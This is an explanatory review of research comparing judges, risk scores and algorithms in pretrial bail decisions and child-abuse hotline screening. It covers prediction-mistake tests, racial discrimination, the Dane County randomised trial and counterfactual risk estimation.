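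The test compares defendants of the same race and age group, sorted into ten bands by predicted risk. A judge who predicts accurately will release those below some level of risk and detain those above it. The judge can set that level anywhere, and can set it differently for each race and age group. Within a group, however, the people released from any band should fail no more often than the people detained from any other band would have. Let x₀ be the features that may affect preferences, b the risk band and U(x₀, b) the highest failure rate among the detained that the lenient judges' records allow. The judge's decisions are defensible only if

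max over b of P(Y = 1 | released, x₀, b) ≤ min over b of U(x₀, b)

Suppose a judge released some people from the riskiest band, 45% of whom failed to appear, and detained some people from the safest band, at most 30% of whom would have failed to appear if released. Detaining some of the first group and releasing the same number from the second would have reduced missed court appearances without jailing more people. The judge's private information would not justify these decisions, because if the judge had used it to pick out people in the riskiest band who were safer than they looked, fewer than 45% of those released would have missed court.

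The data cover the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013. They decided 243,118 cases, and each heard at least 5,000. At least 20% of these judges made systematic prediction mistakes. The test resolves every doubt in a judge's favor, so the judges who passed it did not necessarily predict well. It also allows preferences and private information to differ between judges, which Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison of pooled decisions did not.

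In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) report that every judge who failed the test made their worst errors among the safest fifth or the riskiest fifth of defendants, and most of these errors involved black defendants. These judges behaved as if the difference in risk between the safest and riskiest defendants were smaller than it was. All the judges' decisions about defendants in the middle of the risk range passed the test.

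The result still depends on which features are allowed to affect judges' preferences. A defendant who looks after small children might be more likely to miss court, but a judge might also see more harm in jailing them. If the data omit family circumstances, releasing such defendants would look like a prediction mistake. The findings also predate New York's 2019 reform, which changed when judges can set bail.

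Where the mistakes occur matters for a deferral policy. In a 2022 draft, Rambachan compared the judges who had failed the test with two ways of using an algorithm, scoring each on a weighted combination of missed court dates and unnecessary detentions and taking the worst result that the hidden outcomes allowed. An algorithm that decided only the extreme cases and left the rest to the judge did at least as well as the judge under every weighting, and up to 20% better under some. An algorithm that decided every case did up to 25% worse than the judge under some weightings, and did not improve on the judge when an unnecessary detention counted for between 0.3 and 0.8 of a missed court date.

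These judges may have known something useful about defendants in the middle of the range. An algorithm that took over those cases would lose that information and have no clear mistakes to correct. Replacing the judges who passed the test could also make results worse.

### Discrimination among people with the same outcome

If judges release white defendants more often than black defendants, the gap could reflect discrimination, a difference in average risk, or both. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) separates the two explanations by comparing white and black defendants who would behave the same way if released. The comparison requires only the average risk for each race, which the paper estimates from the near-random assignment of judges.

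The middle judge in the earlier example shows why the average is enough. That judge releases 80% of defendants, made up of 10% who fail to appear and 70% who do appear. Among all the defendants who would appear if released, the share that the judge actually releases is

P(released | would appear) = P(released and appeared) ÷ (1 − average risk)

With an average risk of 14%, this rate is 70 divided by 86, or 81%. For those who would fail, it is 10 divided by 14, or 71%. Calculating both rates separately for each race shows whether a judge treats people of different races differently when their future behaviour would be the same.

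Arnold and colleagues found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and black defendants in New York City was due to this kind of unequal treatment. Their estimates cover 268 judges. *Measuring racial discrimination in bail decisions*, a short summary of the study, describes such discrimination as pervasive. Using a further model, the researchers found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges use race as a clue to risk.

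Errors in the extrapolation can affect the measure of discrimination. If the true average risk in the example is 16% instead of 14%, the judge releases 83% of those who would appear and 63% of those who would fail. An extrapolation that was accurate for one race and two points too low for the other would create a false gap in release rates of about two points among people who would appear and about nine points among people who would fail.

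*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) applies similar methods to risk scores. An algorithm that doesn't use race can still discriminate if its inputs differ by race among people who would behave the same way. For example, if police arrest members of one group more readily, those who would return to court will tend to have longer records, and so higher scores, than people from other groups who would also return. The researchers measured such differences in the inputs and removed them.

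The corrected algorithms eliminated the discrimination and also predicted more accurately, although people often expect fairness to reduce accuracy. Training only on released defendants had introduced errors, which the correction reduced by allowing for the outcomes that detention had hidden. The accuracy measure includes defendants who were never released, so the gain also relies on what the researchers inferred from judge assignment.

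### When judges overrule a risk score

The New York judges in these studies decided without the researchers' algorithms. In many courts, judges now see a risk score and can overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) examined whether judges improve on the score when they overrule it.

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Before deciding, a judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The highest score for a new arrest produced a recommendation to detain, which applied to about 16% of cases. Judges overruled 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

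As in contraction, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how often the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm, but released more of them than it recommended, would therefore do exactly as well as the algorithm.

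Some of the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores were in jail, so the researchers extrapolated the group's failure rate. For each score cut-off, they plotted each judge's release rate for defendants below it against the failure rate among those released, then extended the line to full release. The extensions were short because many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants.

Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and that nearly 70% did worse than releasing people at random. The other 10% were more accurate than the algorithm and reduced the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

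The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm depends on using differences in leniency between judges. With no assumption about the detained defendants, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The estimate does not depend much on extrapolating beyond the most lenient judge. When the researchers stopped at the most lenient judge for each cut-off and used bounds for the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%.

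The comparison with random release is less certain. Among released defendants, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, while the extrapolated rate for all defendants was 14.7%. Since 83% of defendants were released, these figures imply that only about 9% of those jailed would have done so if released, which would mean that judges on average jailed the safer people. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, which makes the standard error for the jailed 17% about six points, so they could easily have been as risky as those released.

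The best judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to predict each judge's decisions from the recorded features, much like the "predicted judge" in New York. The best judges did better than the algorithm that predicted their decisions, while the others did worse. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain unrelated, low-risk defendants.

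The best judges are hard to identify, which makes it difficult to let only them overrule the score and require the others to follow it. Experience, political affiliation and the number of overrides did not predict success, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases did predict performance in the second half, but most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably who was better than the algorithm.

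The court's procedures may also have given judges little chance to do well. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants and hear from lawyers might learn more. The study is strong evidence against unrestricted overrides in courts with similar procedures, but weaker evidence about courts with fuller hearings.

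### Lenient judges who detain people whom strict judges release

The difference between two judges' results describes a particular group of people only if the more lenient judge would release everyone the stricter judge would, plus some others. Economists call this condition monotonicity. In the opening example, the lenient judge released 10% more of all defendants than the middle judge, and the additional failures equaled 2% of all defendants. If monotonicity holds, the additional people released failed at a rate of 20%.

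Judges with different ideas about risk will violate the assumption that a lenient judge releases everyone a stricter judge would. Suppose that, of all defendants, the lenient judge released 15% whom the middle judge would have detained, but detained 5% whom the middle judge would have released. If half of that 5% would have failed to appear, detaining them avoided 2.5 points of failures. For the lenient judge's failures to be two points higher overall, the 15% must have produced 4.5 points, a failure rate of 30%. Dividing the two-point difference in failures by the 10-point difference in releases would give only 20%.

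The calculation can even produce an impossible, negative failure rate for the additional releases. This would happen if only 10% of the newly released people failed, because the lenient judge would then have one point fewer failures than the middle judge.

The mid-Atlantic court showed signs of this problem. If all the judges had ranked defendants the same way, the more lenient ones would have released riskier people and had higher failure rates among those they released. Angelova and colleagues found no such increase. Failure rates also varied widely between judges with the same release rate, which suggests that some were better than others at recognising risk.

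Rambachan's test avoids this objection because it does not need monotonicity. The bounds of 12% to 22% require only that the judges receive comparable cases, whichever defendants each judge chose. Angelova and colleagues' extrapolation does not need monotonicity either, as long as the average relationship between release rates and failure rates continues up to full release. Monotonicity matters most in what economists call the judges design, which uses differences between judges to estimate the effects of a decision, such as the effect of detention on later offending.

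Those studies need only a weaker condition, average monotonicity. Each defendant's chance of detention must generally rise with the judge's harshness, but individual judges can be exceptions. The standard estimate is then a properly weighted average of the effects on individuals. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan, 2026) shows that even this condition can fail when judges differ in skill.

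In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 300 would fail to appear if released. A careful judge misjudges 10% of those who would fail to appear and 10% of those who would appear, and so detains 270 of the first group and 70 of the second, 340 in total. A careless judge misjudges 30% of each group and so detains 210 from each, 420 in total. The careless judge detains more defendants overall but is less likely to detain one who would fail to appear (70%, compared with 90% for the careful judge).

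Mungan proves that such violations occur when evidence is equally informative in both directions and judges have no strong presumption either way. A strong presumption is a default decision, such as acquittal in a criminal trial, that only powerful evidence can change. If judges differ more in their presumptions than in how they read evidence, harsher judges may be harsher towards everyone, and average monotonicity can hold.

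Evidence on whether real decisions satisfy monotonicity is mixed. Mungan cites a study of radiologists that clearly violates it, because those who more often diagnosed pneumonia in healthy patients also missed more real cases. In another study, several judges voted on the same criminal cases, so their disagreements could be observed. About 4% to 11% of cases may have violated average monotonicity, and the resulting errors appeared small under restrictive assumptions. But even a few violations can reverse the sign of an estimate if the effects of detention vary greatly from person to person.

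Bail judges in Harris County, Texas, also appear to differ in more than leniency. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms? (2026)* reports that the judges had distinct ways of deciding and disagreed in patterns that simple rules could describe. The researchers also examined a sample of decisions that the recorded data could not explain. Each involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or case details that the judge mentioned but the dataset lacked. The judges were evidently using some unrecorded information, but this does not establish that it improved their predictions.

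### A better algorithm under every set of hidden outcomes

All these studies assume that the judges are comparable. Liu and colleagues developed a method for cases where an analyst cannot assume even that. They start with an existing algorithm and look for another that would be more accurate for each of two groups, without widening the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions, whatever the hidden outcomes are.

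The analyst needs to check only one of the possible sets of outcomes, the one in which every missing outcome takes the value that makes the existing algorithm correct. No other values could make it harder for a challenger to do better, so a challenger that outperforms the existing algorithm on this set does so on all of them.

Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining all 100 defendants with the same set of features. Judges released 70 of them, of whom 60 appeared and 10 did not. The analyst assumes that the other 30 would all have failed to appear. Detaining everyone is then wrong in 60 cases and releasing everyone is wrong in 40, so releasing everyone makes at least 20 fewer errors, whatever the 30 would have done. If judges had released only 50, then even if all 50 had appeared, the same assumption would give 50 errors for either policy, and the data could not show which was better.

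Liu and colleagues show how to construct the algorithm with the largest guaranteed gain when an improvement of this kind exists for both groups. If none exists, another algorithm may still be better than the current one under the actual outcomes, though not under every possible set of outcomes.

The guarantee applies only when a wrongful detention and a missed court date count as equally bad and every kind of defendant includes some people with each recorded outcome. It therefore excludes any kind that judges always detained. The confidence sets that Liu and colleagues derive also assume ignorability and overlap, and their October 2026 draft does not yet include an application to real data.

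The method could still help settle legal disputes. Under American employment law, even a job-related selection procedure can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. Employers see only the performance of people they hire, so they can argue that the alternative would have let in bad workers. That argument would be hard to defend if the alternative did better no matter how the rejected applicants would have performed.

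The European Union's AI Act requires appropriate accuracy and technical documentation for high-risk systems, and hidden outcomes limit what a developer can truthfully document. Suppose a tool in the court with three judges predicts that every defendant will appear. It is 87% accurate for the people whom the lenient judge released. Its accuracy for all defendants could be anywhere from 78% to 88%, and it is 84% if 40% of the tenth whom that judge detained would fail to appear. A developer could report the range alongside any single figure, with the share of cases that had no observed outcome and the assumption made about those cases.

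## Dane County, Wisconsin: a randomised trial of risk scores shown to judges

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, showed the judge the risk score in only about half of hearings, so that decisions made with and without it could be compared. This comparison was not possible in the mid-Atlantic study of overrides, where every judge saw the score. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) presented the trial's first results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used the same hearings to compare a judge deciding alone, a judge with the score, and an algorithm deciding alone.

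### How the trial worked

The Public Safety Assessment consists of three scores based on a person's age and criminal history. Two are scales from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and the third is a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with other considerations, such as the county's resources, to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. A signature bond releases the defendant on a signed promise to return to court. Cash bail requires a deposit before release, and Wisconsin has no commercial bail bondsmen to put up the money.

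Court staff calculated the scores for every defendant. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not influence the number, so the two groups of defendants should differ only by chance. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record. Much of this information was unrecorded.

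The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses cover 1,891 people, counting only the first hearing for each.

| Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | Without the score (943 hearings) | With the score (948 hearings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
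| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge set cash bail in 25.2% of hearings without the score and 25.6% with it. The rates were nearly equal because two opposite shifts almost cancelled out. When the score recommended cash bail, the judge set it 43% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. When the score recommended a signature bond, the judge's use of cash bail fell from 15% to 11%.

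Overall, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of hearings without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). If seeing the score never moved the judge away from the recommendation, it changed about one decision in 18. In that case, it could not have changed the judge's error rate by more than about six percentage points, however accurate the score was.

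### Why the hidden outcomes cancel out

Setting cash bail more often can prevent new crimes simply by keeping people in jail, so fewer new crimes when the judge sees the score would not prove that the judge's decisions had improved. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore count two kinds of error. The judge can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or set cash bail for someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond. The misclassification rate is the share of all hearings that end in either error.

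The researchers can count the first kind of error but not the second, because nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Let C = 1 mean cash bail and C = 0 a signature bond, and let Y = 1 mean that the person would commit a new crime if given a signature bond. Then

Misclassification rate = P(C = 0, Y = 1) + P(C = 1, Y = 0)

The second term is the cash-bail rate minus the share of defendants who got cash bail and would have offended. That share is in turn everyone who would offend, minus those who got a signature bond and did. Substituting gives

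Misclassification rate = P(C = 1) + 2 × P(C = 0, Y = 1) − P(Y = 1)

The first term is the cash-bail rate, and the second is twice the share of all defendants who got a signature bond and then offended. Both come from the court's records. The last term, the share of all defendants who would offend if everyone got a signature bond, is unknown. But defendants were assigned to groups by case number, so this share is the same in both groups, apart from chance differences, and cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's misclassification rate from the other's.

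In an invented example, each group has 1,000 defendants, and the third column shows what the court's records cannot.

| | Cash bail | Signature bond, then a new crime | Would offend on a signature bond | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 250 | 200 | 300 | 250 + 400 − 300 = 350 |
| With the score | 260 | 180 | 300 | 260 + 360 − 300 = 320 |

The score prevents 30 errors. If 400 people in each group would have offended instead of 300, the error totals would be 250 and 220, and the difference would still be 30. The trial can therefore measure how much the score improves decisions without establishing how good those decisions are overall.

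The same approach works when one error matters more than the other. If an unnecessary cash bail counts w times as much as a signature bond followed by a crime, the change in total harm is

w × (change in the cash-bail rate) + (1 + w) × (change in the share given a signature bond who then offend)

D'Amour points out that analysts using contraction already compare the release rate and failures as a share of all cases. A court that runs a randomised trial can keep using these two quantities, but it has to state how bad it considers each type of error.

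### Did the score help the judge?

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the misclassification rate or in either kind of error. They plot their intervals in a chart, but approximate intervals can be calculated from the counts that Imai and colleagues printed for an earlier version of the data. The table applies the formula to those counts, weighting both kinds of error equally.

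| Outcome | Signature bond, then the outcome, without the score | The same, with the score | Change in misclassification rate with the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New crime | 211 of 943 | 202 of 948 | −1.7 points | −9.0 to +5.5 |
| Missed court date | 218 of 943 | 221 of 948 | +0.8 points | −6.6 to +8.1 |
| New violent crime | 36 of 943 | 44 of 948 | +2.0 points | −3.0 to +7.0 |

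The researchers later revised the outcome records, which lowered the share of defendants who missed court from 29.4% to 18%. This makes the second row the least reliable. The shares for new crime and violent crime changed much less, from 27.7% to 25% and from 5.7% to 5%.

These intervals include effects large enough to matter to a court, although Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise. Without the score, the misclassification rate for new crimes was between 22% and 48%, depending on how many of the people given cash bail would have offended. A fall of nine percentage points from any of these rates would be a large improvement, and a rise of five would be a good reason to withdraw the score. The trial found no evidence of a benefit, but it did not show that there was none.

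Imai and colleagues also looked for effects on particular groups. Their results suggested that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high risk scores, but had little effect on racial differences. The raw counts show a similar pattern by sex. The share of women given cash bail fell from 21% to 16%, while the share of men rose from 26% to 28%. But only 400 of the defendants were women, so a fall of that size could easily be due to chance.

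### Letting the score decide alone

A judge made the decision at every hearing in the trial. The researchers know what the score recommended in each case, but not what would have happened if the court had always followed it.

The score and the judge can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. Among the 943 hearings without the score, the judge gave a signature bond in 195 where the score recommended cash bail. The records show who offended, so if k of these people did, the score would have been right about k and wrong about the other 195 − k. In another 89 hearings the judge set cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond. If u of these people would have offended, the score would have been wrong about u and the judge wrong about 89 − u. Altogether,

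Score's errors − judge's errors = (195 − 2k) + (2u − 89) = 106 − 2k + 2u

The records contain k but not u, which could be anything from 0 to 89. The worst-case bounds on the difference are therefore 178 errors, or 19 percentage points, apart. Random assignment doesn't make u cancel out, because the score didn't decide anyone's case in either group.

Using both groups can narrow the bounds. Suppose that in each group of 1,000 defendants, the score recommends a signature bond for 640. In the first group, the judge follows the recommendation for 540 people, of whom 100 offend and 440 don't. In the second, the judge follows it for 570, of whom 140 offend and 430 don't. Since the groups are alike, at least 140 of the 640 would offend on a signature bond and at least 440 would not. That leaves 60 people whose outcomes are unknown, compared with 100 using only the first group or 70 using only the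 second.

Some comparisons are clear even though the bounds are wide. In Imai and colleagues' counts, only 36 people given a signature bond by the judge without the score went on to commit a violent crime, so k cannot exceed 36. Even if u were zero, the score would have made at least 34 more errors than the judge in predicting violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail in 36% of all hearings, far more often than the judge set it.

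The formal analysis allows for sampling error and adjusts for defendants' characteristics. With new crime as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions, both overall and among non-white and male defendants. For non-white defendants, the score's misclassification rate was also significantly higher than the judge's. There was generally no clear difference between the two in how often someone who then offended would have been given a signature bond.

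Whether the judge was better overall than the score alone depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is. For new crimes, the judge was clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a signature bond followed by a crime. In an earlier version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. If the two errors count equally, the judge was clearly more accurate across all defendants only for violent crime. The score alone was not clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100, so for someone who considers a new crime much worse than an unnecessary cash bail, the trial does not show which was better on new crimes in general.

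This does not necessarily conflict with the New York study, which compared its algorithm with judges at the same jailing rate. The Dane County analysis instead tested a simple points-based score together with the formula that turns it into a recommendation. The formula determines how harsh the recommendations are, so one that recommended cash bail less often might have done better with the same scores.

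### A language model in the judge's place

Researchers can use the records of such a trial to assess any algorithm whose decisions they can work out for past cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried this with Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in April 2024. They gave it the facts about each defendant that go into the Public Safety Assessment, told it to weigh the risk of unnecessary incarceration against the risks of missed court dates and new crimes, and asked for a 0 or a 1 followed by an explanation.

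Llama 3 would also have imposed significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, overall and in every subgroup. As with the score, there was generally no significant difference from the judge in failing to impose cash bail when it was needed. The 2024 version of the article also reported a higher overall misclassification rate for Llama 3.

This is weak evidence of what language models can do now. Llama 3 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and the prompt required it to answer before explaining, so it could not work through the case first. It also had no local outcomes to learn from, no guidance on how to weigh the two errors, and none of the police account that the judge read. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions mostly published between 2010 and 2025, discusses no later test of a language model on bail. It mentions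 language models only as a possible way to use unstructured material, such as clinical reports, in predicting behaviour.

### When to show the score, and when to follow it

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the trial to look for one rule for deciding in which cases to show the judge the score, and another for deciding in which cases the judge should follow it. The second rule is a deferral policy, and the researchers chose it cautiously, so that the score replaces the judge only where this reduces errors even if the hidden outcomes are as unfavourable to the score as possible.

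For new crimes, both rules used the score only for defendants with the violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. Showing the score in those cases alone lowered the estimated misclassification rate by only one percentage point compared with never showing it, and following it in those cases alone improved the estimated worst-case result by just 0.4 points.

The trial also gives little support for showing the score only in high-risk cases. The researchers required the rule for showing it to favour either higher-risk or lower-risk defendants, and the 2024 version reports both. For new crimes, the rule favouring lower-risk defendants did almost as well as the one favouring higher-risk defendants, with a gain of 0.9 points. For missed court dates it did much better, with a gain of 3.2 points compared with 0.1. The researchers also chose each rule and estimated its gain using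 the same hearings, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

### What could make the comparison wrong

The cancellation depends on the score affecting defendants only through the judge's choice of bond. If a judge told defendants that they had a high score, and this changed their behaviour, the share who would offend on a signature bond would no longer be the same in both groups. Conditions of release that the analysis leaves out, such as monitoring, drug testing or orders to stay away from someone, could cause the same problem. If the score led the judge to add monitoring to more signature bonds, some defendants might behave better even if the bond decisions stayed the same. The formula would wrongly count this as the judge becoming better at telling who was dangerous.

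The same judges handled hearings with and without the score. A judge who sees the score in half of cases may learn what it tends to recommend and apply this in the other half, which would make the two groups' decisions more alike and hide some of the score's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that earlier cases did not influence later ones in this way. They kept only each defendant's first case to make this assumption more plausible, and they cite evidence consistent with it. However, a judge can also learn from other defendants' cases.

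All the hearings come from one county, and the analysis treats its few decision-makers as a single judge. If judges differ in how well they use a score, as they did in the mid-Atlantic study, the score's average effect in Dane County may not predict its effect elsewhere.

Cash bail is also different from detention. Some people pay and go home, while some with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them. In Imai and colleagues' counts, 53 of the 238 people given cash bail by a judge who had not seen the score committed a new crime during the follow-up. These recorded outcomes show how people behaved on cash bail, but the analysis depends on how they would have behaved on a signature bond. The misclassification rate also gives equal weight to an unnecessary $500 bail that someone pays the same afternoon and an unnecessary bail that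 keeps someone in jail for weeks.

The misclassification rate also does not measure whether cash bail would prevent a crime. If someone would commit a crime on either kind of bond, setting cash bail counts as the correct decision. Imai and colleagues tried to separate these people from those whose crimes cash bail would prevent and those who would not offend in either case. That requires an assumption about the judge's unrecorded information, and randomly assigning the score cannot guarantee that the assumption holds.

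Finally, the data are interim, covering hearings from the first 12 of the trial's 30 months, about 40% of its cases, with 12 months of follow-up instead of the planned 24. The article published in September 2025 still used them and describes its results as an illustration of the method. The notes to *Package ‘aihuman’* (2025), the software released with the data, say that the researchers do not draw substantive conclusions from these data. The article's summary is more definite, stating that the score did not improve the judge's accuracy and that replacing the judge made it worse.

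### How the result fits with other evidence

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They take the Dane County result as a sign that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The small change in the judge's decisions is better evidence for their view than the accuracy estimates, which have wide uncertainty intervals.

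Most other field studies compare courts before and after they adopted a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending but judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias. Studies of the Public Safety Assessment itself disagree. *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* describes four of them:

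| Study | Releases without a deposit | Missed court dates | New crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Up 20 percentage points | No corresponding change | No corresponding change |
| Second | Up 11 percentage points | No corresponding change | No corresponding change |
| Third | Not given | Down from 30% to 24% | Down from 20% to 15% |
| Fourth | Temporary increase | Longer-term rise | No meaningful change |

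At least three of these courts adopted the score as part of a wider set of reforms, so the studies don't isolate its effect. The document describes an early randomised trial with the same problem. In that trial, a simple risk tool and telephone reminders together raised the share of defendants released without a deposit from 14% to 60%, with no significant change in missed court dates. The effect was far larger than in Dane County, but the judges in that trial had been releasing very few people without a deposit, and the reminders may have helped defendants keep their court dates.

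Laboratory studies suggest that people make limited use of an algorithm's advice. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In another, participants with the advice predicted more accurately than those without it, but less accurately than the algorithm. A study of sentencing in Virginia found that a risk score's influence on judges declined over time, which is evidence against the common worry that judges will come to follow such scores automatically.

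## Child-abuse hotline calls and disease tests: estimating outcomes for cases never examined

The Dane County trial could compare decisions without knowing the hidden outcomes, because random assignment made those outcomes cancel out. Most agencies have only the records of their own past decisions, so they have to estimate the risk in unexamined cases from the examined ones. Researchers have worked on this problem with child-abuse hotline calls and medical tests.

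American child welfare agencies received 4.365 million reports of suspected abuse or neglect in the 2024 fiscal year and accepted 47.1% of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). Much of the research uses records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the county handles calls. State law requires the county to investigate certain allegations of abuse. For the other calls, which mainly allege neglect, a hotline worker called a screener recommends investigating or closing the call, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. If the county investigates, an investigator visits the home and has to finish within 60 days. The family may then receive services, and in severe cases a court can order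 the child's removal.

Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from 1 to 20 produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. This statistical model uses county records to predict whether an investigation would lead to the child's removal from home.

The county's records show how often investigated calls led to removal and how often closed calls led to another report. They do not show how often the closed calls would have led to removal if the county had investigated them, or how often the investigated calls would have led to another report if it had closed them. Screeners could not estimate these rates from experience, because they did not learn what happened to the families after making a recommendation.

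### Which outcome should the score predict?

A screener needs to know how likely a child is to come to harm if the county closes the call without investigating. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* that most risk models instead predict what happens under past decisions. If earlier investigations helped some families, such a model will treat similar families as low-risk.

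Suppose a county receives two types of call, and the outcome is another report about the same child within six months.

| Type of call | Calls | Investigated | New report if closed | New report if investigated | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation helps | 100 | 90 | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| Investigation changes little | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A model trained on all the recorded outcomes rates the first type as safer. If the county used that model to choose which calls to close, it would first close calls about the families who benefit most from an investigation, and half of those families would soon be reported again.

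Coston and colleagues propose a counterfactual risk assessment, which predicts the outcome under one specified decision, here closing the call. Let X be a call's recorded features, Y = 1 a new report, and Y⁰ the outcome if the county closes the call. As before, D = 1 is the decision that reveals the outcome of interest, which in this case is closing the call. A model of past practice estimates P(Y = 1 | X). The counterfactual model estimates

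P(Y⁰ = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)

The two sides are equal if ignorability and overlap hold, because closed calls can then stand in for investigated ones with the same features. The analyst can therefore train the model on closed calls alone. In the example, its estimated risks for the two types would be 50% and 20%.

Coston and colleagues trained both kinds of model on more than 30,000 Allegheny calls and compared the scores with what social workers later did. If the county had investigated the half of calls that the counterfactual model scored highest, it would have included 73% of those that led to a child's removal. Using the model of past practice, it would have included only about half, as it would by choosing at random. The AUC for predicting removal was 0.62 for the counterfactual model and 0.48 for the other. The test was demanding because neither model had trained on removals.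 However, it covered only investigated calls, and an AUC of 0.62 is modest.

Allegheny County no longer predicts new reports. Its Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it dropped that outcome because high scores could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Later versions of its tool predict only removal. Removal is a more serious outcome, but it has a label only after an investigation, so a screener cannot learn from the score what would happen if the county closed the call. The department's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, which is a broader outcome than removal.

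AI models that write analysts' code also tend to choose the wrong outcome unless someone explains the problem. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) gave 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models invented hotline records and asked for code to predict new reports. Without advice on method, the six older models produced 169 usable answers, none of which estimated the risk without an investigation. The five newer models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 34 of 150 answers. In another 86, they mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not correct for it in the code. When the researchers plainly described how investigations affect outcomes, the newer models estimated the right risk in nearly all their answers. But when told to train only on closed calls, the newer models named an assumption behind this method in only 36% of their hotline answers.

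### Weighting and doubly robust estimates

A county may also want to know the average risk across all its calls, or how accurate a model would be on them. Closed calls are not a representative sample, so an analyst has to correct for the difference. Suppose the county receives 1,000 calls, half of them about families with long records of past reports.

| Family's record | Calls | Closed | New report after closing |
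|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 500 | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Long | 500 | 100 | 40 (40%) |

Of the 500 closed calls, 80 led to another report, a rate of 16%. This is too low for all 1,000 calls because most of the closed ones concerned families with short records. The weighting described earlier for released defendants, called inverse-probability weighting, corrects this imbalance. If e(X) is the chance that the county closes a call with features X, the estimated average risk for n calls is

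(1/n) × Σ Dᵢ × Yᵢ ÷ e(Xᵢ)

Closed calls about short-record families get a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and those about long-record families get 1/0.2, or 5. The weighted number of new reports is 40 × 1.25 + 40 × 5 = 250, so the estimated rate is 25%.

An analyst could instead build an outcome model, m(X), which predicts the chance of a new report if the county closes the call, and average its predictions over all 1,000 calls. The doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches:

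(1/n) × Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + Dᵢ × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) ÷ e(Xᵢ) ]

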